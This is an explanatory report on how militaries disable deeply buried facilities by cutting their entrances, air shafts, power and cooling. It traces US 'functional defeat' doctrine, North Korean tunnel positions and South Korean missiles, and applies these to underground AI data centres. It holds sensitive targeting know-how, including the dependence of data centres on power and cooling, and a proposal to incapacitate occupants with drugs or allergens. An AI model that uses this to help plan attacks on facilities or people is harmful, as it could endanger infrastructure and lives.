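# Disabling underground facilities through their entrances, shafts and utilities, and what this means for buried AI data centres

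## Underground facilities and what they need from the surface

Governments and armed forces put some of their most valuable assets underground, including command posts, missiles, weapons plants and shelters for leaders. Conventional bombs cannot reach a hall deep enough in hard rock, and the deepest halls would probably survive nuclear weapons too. But people, air, electricity and equipment have to come in from outside. Military planners have therefore asked for decades whether an attacker can disable a hall that is too deep to destroy, and for how long.

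The question now applies to artificial intelligence because the data centres that train the largest models are big, fixed and valuable, and some people propose to bury them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. By May, the data centre industry was discussing bunkers as an expensive form of protection, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). Russia's state telecoms company, Rostelecom, has raised the idea of moving some data centres underground in talks with the mining company Norilsk, according to a newspaper report relayed in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

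### Covered bunkers and mined tunnels

The US military uses the general term "hard and deeply buried target" for any structure, above or below ground, that was designed to withstand weapons. The standard public description comes from *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a National Research Council study of nuclear weapons that burrow into the ground before exploding. It defines a structure as shallow if the roof of the working space is less than 20 metres down, and deep if 20 metres or more of soil or rock cover it. According to Boyer's *Use of Subterranean Infrastructure in Contemporary Conflicts*, the US Army still used the 20-metre threshold in July 2025.

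The construction method matters at least as much as the depth. To make a "cut-and-cover" bunker, builders dig a hole, put a concrete structure in it and heap earth and rock on top. Sepp (2000), in *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a study for the US Air War College, put the depth limit of this method at perhaps 100 feet (30 metres) and estimated that the vast majority of underground facilities were of this kind. One of the National Research Council's examples is a national command bunker on the edge of a city. Its two-metre concrete roof lies under 11 metres of soil, crushed rock and two concrete "burster slabs", meant to set off a bomb before it reaches the roof. Sepp had no doubt that conventional munitions could defeat bunkers like this. Adding more cover costs money, as does building a better penetrator.

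To build a mined tunnel, crews bore into solid rock, often straight into the side of a mountain, and the mountain becomes the roof. The rock, soil or concrete above the hall is its overburden. A horizontal tunnel into a high ridge gains hundreds of metres of overburden without deep digging. Protection depends on the shortest distance from the hall to open air in any direction, including sideways to the slope. Sepp cites studies by two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE, which judged a hall essentially invulnerable once that distance reached 2,000 feet, or about 600 metres. He traces the figure to work from the early 1960s on surviving nuclear attack and doubts that most threats require that much distance.

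People, vehicles and equipment enter and leave through a portal, which is the mouth of a tunnel. A shaft is a vertical or steep passage to the surface, usually for air, cables or lifts. Blast doors between the portal and the halls stop the pressure wave from an explosion outside from travelling down the tunnel.

One example in the 2005 study, a reserve command post for strategic nuclear forces, has all of these parts. It is in mountains more than 200 kilometres from the nearest sizeable town. The working area has several levels and lies under 400 to 700 metres of a single mass of quartzite sandstone. It has two horizontal entrances, one 7 metres wide and the other 9, each with a reinforced concrete face and a pair of sliding blast doors more than 0.7 metres thick. The third entrance is a vertical shaft under a concrete slab.

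Designers can protect the way in with a long tunnel instead of doors. Sepp reports a rule that a tunnel 500 times as long as it is wide will fully damp a blast wave before it reaches the far end. A tunnel 16 feet (5 metres) across would have to be 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) long, which is why many builders prefer doors. A tunnel of that length also makes the hall harder to find, though it does not hide the portal. An observer who knows only where the portal is would have to search some 4,600 acres (nearly 19 square kilometres) for the hall.

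### How many there are, and how deep

The US Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets in the territory of potential adversaries by the time of the 2005 study. About a fifth had a strategic function, such as commanding forces, protecting leaders or making and storing weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles. Over half of those strategic sites were in or near cities. The number of known strategic sites was rising by about 10 per cent a year, more because intelligence agencies were finding existing sites than because countries were building new ones, so the true total was presumably higher.

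Most of the 10,000 were shallow, and many had the equivalent of less than 3 metres of concrete above them. The difficult group was much smaller. Many command complexes and missile tunnels lay between 100 and 400 metres down, most of them at less than 250 metres, and a few lay at 500 or even 700 metres in sound granite or limestone.

Penetrating weapons fall far short of those depths. The National Research Council estimated that they could get at most about 7 metres into medium-strength rock. To wreck the hall, an attacker must rely on shock travelling through the rest of the mountain, and only a nuclear explosion produces enough. Even then, the council calculated that a 300-kiloton penetrating weapon could destroy targets with high probability only down to about 200 metres, and a one-megaton weapon down to about 300. These limits are generous, since the council assumed that the attacker knew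 exactly where the hall was and that the weapon arrived and worked. Near a city, such an attack could kill or injure from thousands of people to more than a million.

### Physical and functional defeat

An underground facility can be defeated physically, by destroying its working halls and their contents, or functionally, by stopping it from doing its job for some period without destroying it. The National Research Council confined its calculations to physical destruction, but noted that an attacker might also degrade a facility's function, or the network it belongs to, and leave the structure standing. When the Air Force Research Laboratory asked industry for ideas, it defined functional defeat as denying or disrupting a target's use "for some period of time", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory's test case was a command centre in a granite mountain with two portals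 and 60 metres of rock over each. Officials of the Pentagon's special weapons agency were already speaking of "functional kill" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep* (1997).

Unlike a collapsed hall, a blocked portal can be dug out. A functional attack should therefore be measured by its reopening time, which is how long the entrance or utility stays out of use. Reopening time depends as much on the defender's excavators, spare parts and crews as on the attacker's weapons, and also on whether the attacker strikes again.

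The attacker also has to judge whether the attack worked, which is called damage assessment. A photograph may be enough for a surface building, but at a tunnel it shows only the rubble at the portal, not the state of the hall behind it. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a report by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government, lists damage assessment as a separate problem, alongside finding a site, working out what it does and shutting it down. The report also suggests that sensors that detect vibration from machinery could help show whether a countermeasure had worked.

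### Access, air and utilities

An attacker can deny a buried facility three things without touching its halls: access, air and utilities.

Closing the portals stops vehicles, fuel, spare parts, raw material and relief crews from going in, and finished goods or weapons from coming out, though machines already inside may keep running. For some targets, stopping this movement is all an attacker wants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* argues that when dangerous material lies deep underground, the sensible course is to seal every entrance by conventional means and keep the site sealed until troops can take it, because blowing it open might scatter the material. Sepp thought sealing realistic mainly for smaller sites, because an attacker can never be sure of having found all the openings, and mines commonly have emergency escape shafts that reach the surface or stop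 just short of it. Defenders also place portals where they are harder to attack. The 2005 study describes missile tunnels whose entrances sit behind protective berms and face away from the direct lines of approach.

Air shafts supply both the crew and any engines inside. A site can shut out the atmosphere for a while by recirculating its own air through filters, but a diesel generator needs a constant supply of outside air to burn its fuel. Loss of air therefore limits how long a crew can stay, and it can also stop the power in a site that generates its own electricity from fuel. Sepp expected conditions inside to change slowly. With the environmental controls off, the place might get stuffy, but the surrounding rock would keep temperature and humidity fairly steady for the first day. That can hold only where the machinery gives off little heat.

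The utilities are power, water, cooling and communications. Cutting them stops the machines, or leaves a command post unable to receive information or send orders, even if every door is open. Happer and colleagues, looking for places where sensors might detect activity below, listed the surface connections they would expect: ventilation openings, the intakes and exhausts of emergency generators, power lines and transformers, and exposed water and sewer pipes. A complete absence of such connections is, in Sepp's words, "neither realistic nor preferred", because most facilities do daily work and use the same grid, water and sewers as everyone else. Building deeper does not protect these connections. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' design manual *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003) notes that a deep facility's entrances, exits and communication links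 are shallow or above ground, and that designers must protect each of them separately.

Builders know that these facilities depend on the surface, and they install backups. The strategic sites in the 2005 study typically had redundant ventilation, power and communications, and Boyer notes that some military facilities can run for extended periods without outside support. Sepp accepted that cutting the main supply would not necessarily leave a facility without power.

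The Corps of Engineers manual, which reprints a 1986 text and which the Pentagon has since cancelled, describes how a site switches to its backups. In normal times the site buys power from a utility and sheds heat through ordinary cooling towers outside. On an alert it starts its own generators. Under attack it isolates its ventilation, burns fuel from protected tanks, and rejects heat into protected cooling towers and a "heat sink", a reserve of cooling that staff must keep at the right temperature beforehand because warning may come too late to chill it. According to the manual, the period from sealing up, or from the first detonation, to the end of the attack can last from minutes to days. If the site stops working because it is damaged or runs out of cooling water, fuel or oxygen, the manual calls what follows "disaster conditions". Reserves delay the effect of a cut for a time that depends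 on how much the site stores and how fast it uses it.

Access, air and utilities also depend on one another. Tanker lorries refill the fuel tanks through a portal or from the surface, and the crew sent to repair a cut cable or clear a blocked intake may have to come out through the same portal. A site that could keep running after losing any one of them might shut down if it lost two.

### Storage and continuous operation

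The effect of cutting a facility's connections to the surface depends mostly on what the facility is for. The Corps of Engineers manual sorts protected sites by how they behave under attack. Stores of archives, art and other valued material close their doors and dampers and wait. Underground industrial plants stop work, seal themselves and restart after repairs. Command centres, radars and missile launch centres have to keep working throughout, so the essential parts of their air and cooling systems must survive along with the halls.

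The important difference for functional defeat is that a storage tunnel needs an open entrance only when something goes in or out, while a plant that runs continuously needs its utilities all the time.

A missile tunnel is used almost entirely for storage. The 2005 study describes one with two entrances that shelters short-range ballistic missiles with chemical warheads under 120 metres of soil, weathered rock and limestone. Crews fit the warheads in a maintenance area inside, and the missiles then have to come out before they can be used. They can stay behind closed doors for weeks, and a power cut is only a nuisance. But if the entrances are closed when the missiles are needed for launch, the missiles can't be used until the entrances reopen.

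Uranium centrifuges depend more on the surface than stored goods do. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use, and they need steady electricity for as long as they run. A power failure therefore stops enrichment at once. A blocked tunnel does not necessarily do so, because cylinders of material pass through the portal only now and then. Uranium that has already been enriched can be stored without power, so an attack that stops the centrifuges may not affect the stockpile.

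AI data centres are among the underground facilities most dependent on power and cooling. A training cluster, a large set of chips networked to work as one system, runs only while it has power, and nearly all the electricity its computers use turns into heat that must be removed about as fast as it is produced. According to the manual, removing heat with outside air alone "quickly becomes impractical" even in far more modest installations. A cluster's inputs and outputs are data, which travel by cable, so a blocked portal, which would disable a missile tunnel, might leave the chips computing for some time, until a part failed that nobody could replace or the fuel ran low. Loss of power would stop them immediately unless the site could supply its own, and loss of cooling would stop them once the heat sink could absorb no more heat.

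## How functional defeat became American doctrine, 1991 to 2008

### The lesson of the Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft showed that precision-guided bombs could destroy almost any building above ground and most shallow bunkers. They flew nearly 2,000 sorties against national leaders, command and communications centres, and suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites, the kinds of target governments usually protect best. According to Sepp, most of these targets were on the surface or in shallow bunkers.

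Governments that feared American bombing began to build inside mountains. *Underground Facilities* (Richelson 2012), a collection of declassified documents, includes the example of Libya. After the United States drew international attention to an above-ground Libyan chemical weapons plant, Libya started an underground one in the mountains near Tarhunah, about 60 kilometres from Tripoli. Activity outside the site had stopped by June 1996. Tunnelling was also getting faster. Sepp reports that machines of the late 1990s could drive a tunnel 6 metres wide at 200 metres a day. At that rate, crews could bore a 3-kilometre entrance tunnel, long enough to damp a blast wave without any doors, in about two weeks.

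The war also showed how little an attacker learns about damage underground. During the fighting the US Air Force developed a 5,000-pound bomb for the hardest bunkers and dropped two of them. Analysts judged one of the strikes mainly from images of smoke coming out of an entrance, according to *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035* (Hart, 2012), a US Air War College paper. In 1996 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the air campaign and listed "assessment of functional damage" among the problems the Pentagon had still not solved.

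### The 1997 argument for "functional kill"

Major General Gary Curtin directed the Defense Special Weapons Agency, formerly the Defense Nuclear Agency, and George Ullrich was his civilian deputy. On 16 July 1997 they told defence reporters in Washington why they no longer thought destroying tunnels was the right aim. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed their remarks that October.

Their case starts with the limits of conventional bombs. A penetrator is a narrow bomb with a very hard case that burrows before it explodes. Ullrich thought the Air Force's newest design might get through 100 feet (30 metres) of soil, but only a few tens of feet of rock or reinforced concrete. Making the bomb faster helps only up to a certain speed, above which the case wears away as it bores in and the bomb stops shallower than a slower one would. The agency had also looked at shaped charges, two-stage weapons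 and rocket boosters, and found only small gains, which a builder can cancel by choosing a bigger mountain.

Later estimates support Ullrich. Hart describes a tactic in which two rocket-boosted penetrators strike one behind the other. In moderately hard rock they might reach 40 metres, still far short of the deeper tunnels.

Nuclear weapons were the traditional way to destroy such places outright. Curtin said that they were unacceptable in most cases, and Ullrich added that some tunnels were deep enough to be hard to destroy even with a nuclear weapon. Sepp explained the objection more fully three years later. An attacker often does not know a site's exact location, layout or contents, and a nuclear explosion might scatter chemical or biological agents stored there. The political consequences could also be worse than any American government would accept. By his account, the Clinton administration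 had overturned an earlier plan to use nuclear bombs on deeply buried targets.

The next step in the argument was that every facility depends on the surface. Ullrich distinguished missile tunnels, which an attacker can deal with simply by blocking the way in and out, from facilities whose occupants can seal themselves in. The second kind is harder to deal with, but it cannot survive "over the long term" without what he called "umbilicals", such as power and water. He expected each site to have its own weak points.

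Curtin concluded that an attacker should find and shut down the systems that keep a site working, rather than try to destroy the site itself. He mentioned power, communications, ventilation, entrances and the pad outside from which a missile is launched. This was "functional kill", which he said would put a facility out of action "for a period of time but not forever".

The physics in this argument has held up well. The claim about dependence is also sound, but it is weaker than it looks because it depends on how long "the long term" is. A command post with a month of fuel and filtered air does not need its outside connections during a two-week war. Functional kill was also still a research programme in 1997, and Curtin and Ullrich had few results to report. Their agency was setting off explosives in tunnels at the Nevada nuclear test site, and Curtin told the reporters that there was "no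 conclusion that I can give to you".

### From research programme to planning language

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, made the defeat of hard and deeply buried targets a formal objective in 1999. Hart traces the decision to shortfalls the services found after the 1991 attacks. The Pentagon's science plan for 2000 then set the aim of defeating the military capability inside a facility as well as the structure.

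The same plan agreed with Curtin but played down the term "functional defeat" because it limited people's thinking "to measures directed at within-facility capabilities". The plan preferred "full-dimensional" defeat, which covers a facility's internal weak points, its external ones, and the network it serves. A command post is no use if it can't reach the forces it commands, so an attacker might do better to strike a relay station many kilometres away than anything at the site.

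The planners divided the work into five tasks: detecting a site, characterising it, planning the attack, defeating the site and assessing the result. They defined defeat as either physical destruction or the disruption of a function essential to the mission, so disabling a facility now formally counted as defeating it. Hart points out that detection, characterisation and assessment depend heavily on intelligence, which leaves only planning the attack and defeating the site mainly to planners and weapons.

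In his study, also from 2000, Sepp considered how to attack each part of a facility. He deliberately left out air-dropped bombs, which other programmes were already developing. He suggested entombing a small site with explosive charges at every opening, perhaps using a fast-expanding version of household insulation foam to seal the gaps. Attackers could cut the power supply where the lines enter. High-power microwave weapons, which burn out electronics with a burst of radio energy, could send that energy down a site's antennas and cables, so it might be better to leave the antennas standing. Computer viruses might work too, although he expected the most secure sites to have few outside connections.

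Sepp also suggested targeting the people inside by spoiling the air with foul smells, allergens or incapacitating drugs, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids toxic chemicals as a method of warfare. Several of his other proposals were speculative, and many needed soldiers on or near the site. He accepted that no single method would be enough, and that entering through the main tunnel would be slow and would probably lead to deaths.

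Sepp also argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if opponents responded by digging deeper, because digging would cost them enormous sums. This argument depends on opponents spending more than the United States, but a state that already has mountains and boring machines may be able to add 100 metres of rock for less than the United States would spend developing a weapon to penetrate it.

About a decade later, the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking industry for non-nuclear concepts. Its request appears to date from about 2011, since it had a 20-year horizon and planned a demonstration for around 2031. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the laboratory wanted concepts that existing or planned aircraft could deliver to the target or close to it. Its model target had 60 metres of granite over the portals, 50 percent more than Hart's best case for conventional penetrators.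 Bombing through that much rock was not a realistic option, so the laboratory was in effect asking how to shut the facility down from outside.

### The nuclear penetrator

While one part of the Pentagon developed functional kill, another studied how to destroy the same targets with nuclear weapons. In 1997, the year of Curtin and Ullrich's briefing, the Defense and Energy departments ran a research programme on nuclear options for the most difficult buried sites. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Keeps Options Open on Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons* (2002) calls it Project Sand Dune.

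The programme became public through a report that Congress had required from the two departments. The report, dated July 2001, was submitted in October, and two campaign groups released it in December. In the passage that drew most attention, the departments admitted that current plans would not let the United States hold every known or suspected site "at risk for destruction, especially the deep underground facilities". Holding a target at risk means being able to attack it successfully if ordered to. The departments were judging success by destruction, the test Curtin had wanted to give up. An attacker might still be able to put a deep site out of action for weeks without destroying it.

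In *Report Says U.S. Studying New Nuclear Capabilities*, Bleek identified two possible justifications in the report for new nuclear weapons. One was the depth of the targets, and the other was that a nuclear explosion can destroy chemical and biological agents along with their containers, whereas conventional explosives may only scatter the agents. The United States already had a nuclear bomb that could burrow a short way into rock or concrete, the B61-11, deployed in 1996. The departments considered the existing stockpile poorly suited because it had not been designed to hit buried targets or destroy agents. They had completed initial studies of how to modify existing weapons and set up a joint group to define a possible design study, but had not decided to build anything. A 1993 law also prohibited research and development on new nuclear weapons with yields below five kilotons.

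The George W. Bush administration later sought money to study the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, an existing nuclear bomb in a much stronger case. Congress lifted the 1993 restriction in 2003 but refused to fund the penetrator for 2005. The administration dropped its request in October 2005.

Supporters wanted the weapon because a nuclear explosion a few metres underground sends far more of its energy into the rock than one at the surface, so a smaller bomb can crush a deeper hall. Opponents replied that no penetrator could go deep enough to contain the explosion, so fallout would still escape. The National Research Council's 2005 study found that exploding the weapon underground does increase the shock, but its limits on penetration depth and its casualty estimates supported the opponents.

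Ending the nuclear penetrator programme mainly affected sites at intermediate depths, where it removed the option of destruction. Conventional bombs could deal with shallow bunkers. Between a few tens of metres and about 300 metres, the penetrator would have offered an alternative to functional defeat, though few presidents would have been willing to use it. It would probably have failed against deeper sites, which included some of the most important, so planners would have needed a way to disable those whatever Congress decided.

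Not all officers accepted that disabling a site was enough. In *Bedrock Prime*, a US Army staff college thesis, Dudas (2012) called nuclear weapons a last resort and "virtually unusable" because of their wider effects. Yet he wanted a demonstrated ability to penetrate thousands of feet of earth, rock and concrete and remove a target precisely. No known weapon comes close to that, though the goal is understandable because destroying a hall would put it out of use permanently.

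The Air Force took a middle course and built a much larger conventional bomb. Its tests had shown that 2,000-pound penetrators were ineffective against facilities under rock, even when aircraft skipped the bombs into the tunnel entrance. Hart reports that weapon designers thought it would take a bomb of 20,000 to 30,000 pounds to break the blast doors and drive a destructive pressure wave through a tunnel complex. After a Pentagon advisory panel took up the problem in 2004, work began on the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which the United States later used against Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. The entrance tests also matter for functional defeat, because they show that an attacker who can easily see a portal can still have trouble doing lasting damage through it.

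### What outsiders can see

Curtin considered intelligence the biggest problem with tunnels. Analysts can photograph a covered bunker from above during construction and see its walls and rooms before the roof goes on. At a tunnel they see an entrance and a growing heap of excavated rock, which shows roughly how much space the crews have dug but not where it is. Sepp's example is a water project near Boston with 17 miles (27 kilometres) of tunnel about 16 feet (5 metres) wide. It would produce some 850,000 cubic yards (650,000 cubic metres) of rock, and only occasional shafts would show on the surface which way the tunnel ran.

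According to Richelson, intelligence agencies must confirm that a facility exists at a given place and work out what it is for. They then need details such as its size, layout, equipment and staff. If the site may become a target, they also need to know the local geology, the depth of the halls and the strength of any added protection. Sepp expected a site's shape, depth and purpose to be harder to establish than its location.

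Sepp reviewed the ways of looking into the ground that were available around 2000, most of which came from mining and oil exploration:

- Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses down and records the echoes. It sees through about 15 feet (5 metres) of sand at best and fails in wet clay. It might find buried cables and pipes, but not a deep hall.
- Seismic surveys do the same with shock waves, and work well below 100 metres. Someone has to place the sensors and set off the shocks. Sepp imagined scattering sensors on spikes from the air and using bombs to make the shocks.
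- Gravity surveys detect a cavity because empty space has less mass than rock and so pulls slightly less. The instruments of the time could take up to half an hour at each point, sometimes with points only a metre apart, and needed the altitude to within 10 centimetres. Sepp hoped that small drones could one day carry a faster version.

Aircraft, satellites and people supply most of the remaining evidence. Thermal cameras can pick up warm air from vents, and comparing images taken at different times shows new roads or spoil. Construction workers and defectors can describe the interior. Builders respond with camouflage and decoys, including fake vents with heaters inside, dummy antennas and false entrances. A disguise that works against one kind of sensor may fail against another, so Sepp wanted agencies to combine all their sources.

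The US government had reached a similar view. In 1997 it set up the Underground Facility Analysis Center, which belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency and draws staff from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the US Geological Survey and others. According to Richelson, the center grew from 20 people to 240 by 2009.

Functional defeat makes the targets easier to find but requires more knowledge of how a facility works. Vents, power lines and portals are at the surface, where cameras can see them, while the position of an underground hall may remain a guess. Sepp notes that a weapon meant to destroy a facility may fail if it misses by only 50 feet (15 metres). But to disable a site, an attacker has to know which of the visible lines matter, what reserves back them up, and whether there is another way out. Ullrich thought conventional attack was promising only if sensors could show what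 each part of a facility did and where it was.

Damage assessment has improved less than the weapons. Hart wrote in 2012 that no existing sensor could survive a penetrating bomb's impact and report what had happened inside. In July 2025, more than two weeks after American bombs hit Fordow, the agency that helped design them still could not say whether they had reached the buried halls, according to *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes* (2025).

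### The Afghan caves

American forces tried some of these ideas in Afghanistan in late 2001, when al-Qaeda fighters took refuge in caves. PBS reported at the time that aircraft were using one type of bomb that could burrow through 20 feet (6 metres) of rock and another designed to hit a cave entrance and seal it. Hart describes a third, the BLU-118/B, whose explosive keeps the pressure high for longer than an ordinary charge, making it more lethal in confined spaces. He warns that multiple barriers inside an entrance can make this bomb ineffective.

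In August 2007, nearly six years after the bombing, a team of engineers inspected the damage at several cave sites at Tora Bora, in eastern Afghanistan. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had absorbed Curtin and Ullrich's organisation in 1998, sent the team at the request of the US air command for the region. Such inspections are rare because an attacker seldom controls the ground it has bombed.

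The agency's director, James Tegnelia, told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony on 12 March 2008 that recent assessments in the field had shown that "we have not progressed as much as we had initially believed". He wrote that "in this contest, the defense is prevailing" and that American capabilities were at risk of falling farther behind. His testimony appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Technologies to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008).

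Tegnelia gave no results for individual caves. He said only that the Tora Bora visit had improved the agency's understanding of how well its weapons worked, and he gave his verdict in a separate part of the statement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth* linked that verdict to the visit, very likely correctly, but it is unclear what disappointed the inspectors. The bombs may have failed to penetrate or to kill people deep inside, or the sealed entrances may have been easy to dig out.

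The two kinds of failure would have different implications. Tegnelia's examples of work that had fallen short were the explosives designed for confined spaces and the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which was still in development. Both are weapons, which suggests that he was describing the limits of physical attack, much as Ullrich had done 11 years earlier. Caves are also a poor test of an attack on utilities. Fighters who sleep on the ground and cook over fires don't depend on a power grid, so an attacker can only deny them use of the entrance.

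Tegnelia mostly wanted better weapons, including the big penetrator and explosives based on new principles, along with better computer models. He also said that engineers from his agency worked full time at the Underground Facility Analysis Center, studying how particular sites were built and operated and where they might be vulnerable. Functional defeat depends more on this kind of analysis than on larger bombs.

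### Functional effects in current doctrine

The US military did not abandon the idea after this setback. Reviewing the field four years later, Hart thought new tunnelling and concrete technology might make existing penetrators obsolete, and saw this as a reason to rely more on full-dimensional defeat.

Functional effects are now an ordinary part of American targeting. The joint targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, defines a target by the function it performs for an adversary. It also divides damage assessment into physical damage, functional damage and the effect on the target's wider system. For instance, a power station with a wrecked switchyard and an intact turbine hall has little physical damage but may be unable to supply any power.

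In a February 2019 interview reported by Marine Corps Times, Brigadier General Craig Baker, then vice commander of the US 12th Air Force, applied this idea to tunnels. He said that flattening a site in the Second World War meant sending a whole squadron, whereas a single guided bomb can now produce a chosen effect, such as hitting one room or cutting off power, ventilation or communications. Blocking the air supply, he said, may have the same effect on the people inside as a weapon exploding among them. He also saw an advantage in leaving the structure standing, because there would be less to rebuild after the war and American forces might want to use it.

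Baker said a drone crew can learn who comes and goes, and what materials the lorries carry, by watching an entrance for weeks or months. But without the builder's drawings, the layout under the mountain is "really a best guess", and planners have to allow for that when they choose how to attack.

In May 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States needed to invest more in dealing with hard and deeply buried targets. "Everybody is going underground," he said (Defense One, 2026).

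## North Korea: planning against tunnel entrances, and a test site sealed and reopened

### What North Korea has put underground

North Korea's army learned to use tunnels during the Korean War (1950–1953), while under American bombing. In *Subterranean Warfare* (2000), Heilig, a US Army major, describes how Chinese and North Korean troops began with simple passages between their positions and ended with complexes where they could sleep and eat. Some tunnels had room for small supply trucks. Heilig notes that the tunnels sheltered troops from heavy bombardment and kept the attackers from judging their numbers.

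The country now keeps artillery, missile launchers, aircraft, naval vessels, factories and command posts in tunnels. A paper by Captain James Dennis in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* describes radars that rise out of lift shafts like periscopes, and storage tunnels a kilometre or more long, some of which could hide the population of a nearby city.

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many underground sites the country has. *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022), from the AccessDPRK mapping project, reports more than 2,500 publicly verified sites. Most are artillery positions, factories, storage sites, air bases or parts of missile bases. It also mentions estimates of up to 14,000 that include civilian sites. That top figure is higher than the roughly 10,000 buried targets American intelligence had counted in all potential adversaries by 2005, so it almost certainly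 uses a looser definition.

Estimates for particular kinds of site vary just as much. The National Interest's *North Korea's Secret Strategy in a War with America* cites a South Korean military journal's report that the United States believed there were 6,000 to 8,000 shelters for the leadership alone. That is more than twice the number of verified sites of every kind. The information reportedly came from defectors, who may have been wrong, though small shelters would be hard to see from space. Asia Times reports that in 2004 the North Korean government ordered 800 to 1,200 bunkers for troops near the border and intended some as decoys.

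Dennis estimated that there were 200 to 500 hardened artillery sites along the western and central parts of the front, with more behind them for supplies and reserves. Heilig wrote of several thousand fortified gun and heavy mortar positions. The figures may be compatible, since one site can contain several positions, but both are old. The Nautilus Institute dates Dennis's paper to 1986.

Researchers have better information on individual missile bases. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has used satellite images to describe several that North Korea has never declared. At Kal-gol, one of three bases in the belt nearest the border, CSIS counts ten underground facilities. They shelter vehicles that carry ballistic missiles and would leave the base in wartime to launch them. Another base, at Hoejung-ni, is 338 kilometres north of the border zone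 and 25 kilometres from China. According to CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* (2022), it has two underground facilities and will probably house intercontinental missiles.

North Korea's known nuclear plants are mostly on the surface. *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022), from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, describes reactors, a fuel plant and a reported centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, all in ordinary buildings. The main exception is the test site at Punggye-ri, where the work must be done inside a mountain. North Korea also still builds above ground for its rocket forces. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) identifies at least 21 identical drive-through buildings that appeared between 2023 and early 2025, a few kilometres from the border. Each is about 52 metres long and could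 shelter a launch vehicle.

### Why a blocked entrance silences a gun

The guns nearest the border threaten Seoul, a city of more than nine million people roughly 50 kilometres away. Dennis wrote that the North Korean army places its hardened sites close enough to the border that two-thirds of a gun's range falls inside South Korea.

A gun inside a hill is hard to hit, but it can't fire from there. Crews have to bring it to the mouth of the tunnel or to a prepared position outside. According to Heilig, they can move it back under cover almost immediately after firing. This defeats the usual method against artillery, in which radar tracks the incoming shells, a computer works out where they came from, and other guns fire back. By the time the return fire arrives, the gun may be inside again.

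The entrance, however, does not move, so an attacker who knows its position can strike it before the gun comes out or while the crew is reloading inside. If the strike brings down enough rock to block a heavy vehicle, the gun cannot get out to fire, even though it is undamaged. George Ullrich had made the same point about missile tunnels in 1997.

The closure also does not have to last as long as it would for a command post with its own reserves. A gun that threatens Seoul does most of its damage in the first hours, and closing its tunnel for two or three days might give South Korean and American forces enough time to evacuate people or capture the ground.

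Whether destroying a tunnel entrance is a success depends on the purpose of the attack. In Heilig's account of Vietnam, American soldiers lowered hundreds of pounds of explosives into Viet Cong tunnels, but the blasts often destroyed only the entrance, which the Viet Cong came back and repaired. Heilig treats this as a failure, and it was one, because the soldiers wanted to destroy the whole tunnel. Against a gun position, the same result would be a success until the defenders dug the entrance out.

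### The defender's answers

North Korea's builders make the entrances harder to close in several ways, such as putting them on the reverse slope, the side of the hill facing away from the enemy. Shells from the south then tend to hit the wrong side of the hill or pass over the top. Heilig adds that the positions have several feet of reinforced concrete in addition to the natural cover, and he thought they would be virtually impossible for American artillery to detect and destroy. An aircraft or a guided missile that dives steeply can still reach a reverse slope if the attacker knows where the entrance is.

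Extra exits are probably better protection. According to CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea*, the main underground facility at the Yusang-ni missile base has two entrances about 400 metres apart, on the north and south slopes of a ridge. An attacker would have to close both, and closing only one would achieve almost nothing if the tunnels connect. CSIS also identifies at least three probable air shafts on the ridge above. Closing those would worsen conditions for the crews but would not stop a parked launcher from driving out.

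If each of Dennis's 200 to 500 sites had two usable exits, an attacker would have to close 400 to 1,000 entrances in the first hours and then watch them all for digging. Decoys and unknown sites would add to the work, and the defenders would need only some of their guns to keep firing.

A shortage of supplies may limit North Korea's defence more than blocked tunnels would. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2021 that underground roads and military facilities would help the regime survive a war, but that the country might have supplies for only two to three months of "defensive combat operations" (Bloomberg, 2021). Blocking a tunnel for three months could therefore keep it out of use for the whole war.

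### South Korea's missiles

South Korea began developing a missile for use against artillery in tunnels after North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island in November 2010 and killed four people. The Korean Tactical Surface-to-Surface Missile (KTSSM) is a short-range guided missile with a penetrating warhead. Collapsing the tunnel entrance would trap the gun inside, so the missile does not need to reach it.

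The first version, KTSSM-I, has a range of 180 kilometres, enough to reach the guns near the border but far too short to reach a base such as Hoejung-ni. Analysts at Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear weapons, studied its launch sites and were surprised at how exposed the missiles were. The launchers sit close together in above-ground blockhouses with no earth over them. The analysts estimate that the blockhouses can probably withstand less than 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, about twice normal air pressure. The sites are also within range of North Korea's nuclear-armed short-range missiles. In August 2024 Kim Jong Un attended a ceremony for 250 new launchers, which could carry about 1,000 such missiles.

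This weakness could make a crisis more dangerous by giving both sides a reason to fire early. South Korea needs the KTSSM in the opening minutes, when the North's guns can do the most harm, and could lose many of its missiles if the North struck first. South Korea has been developing a longer-range, truck-launched version, which would be harder to find.

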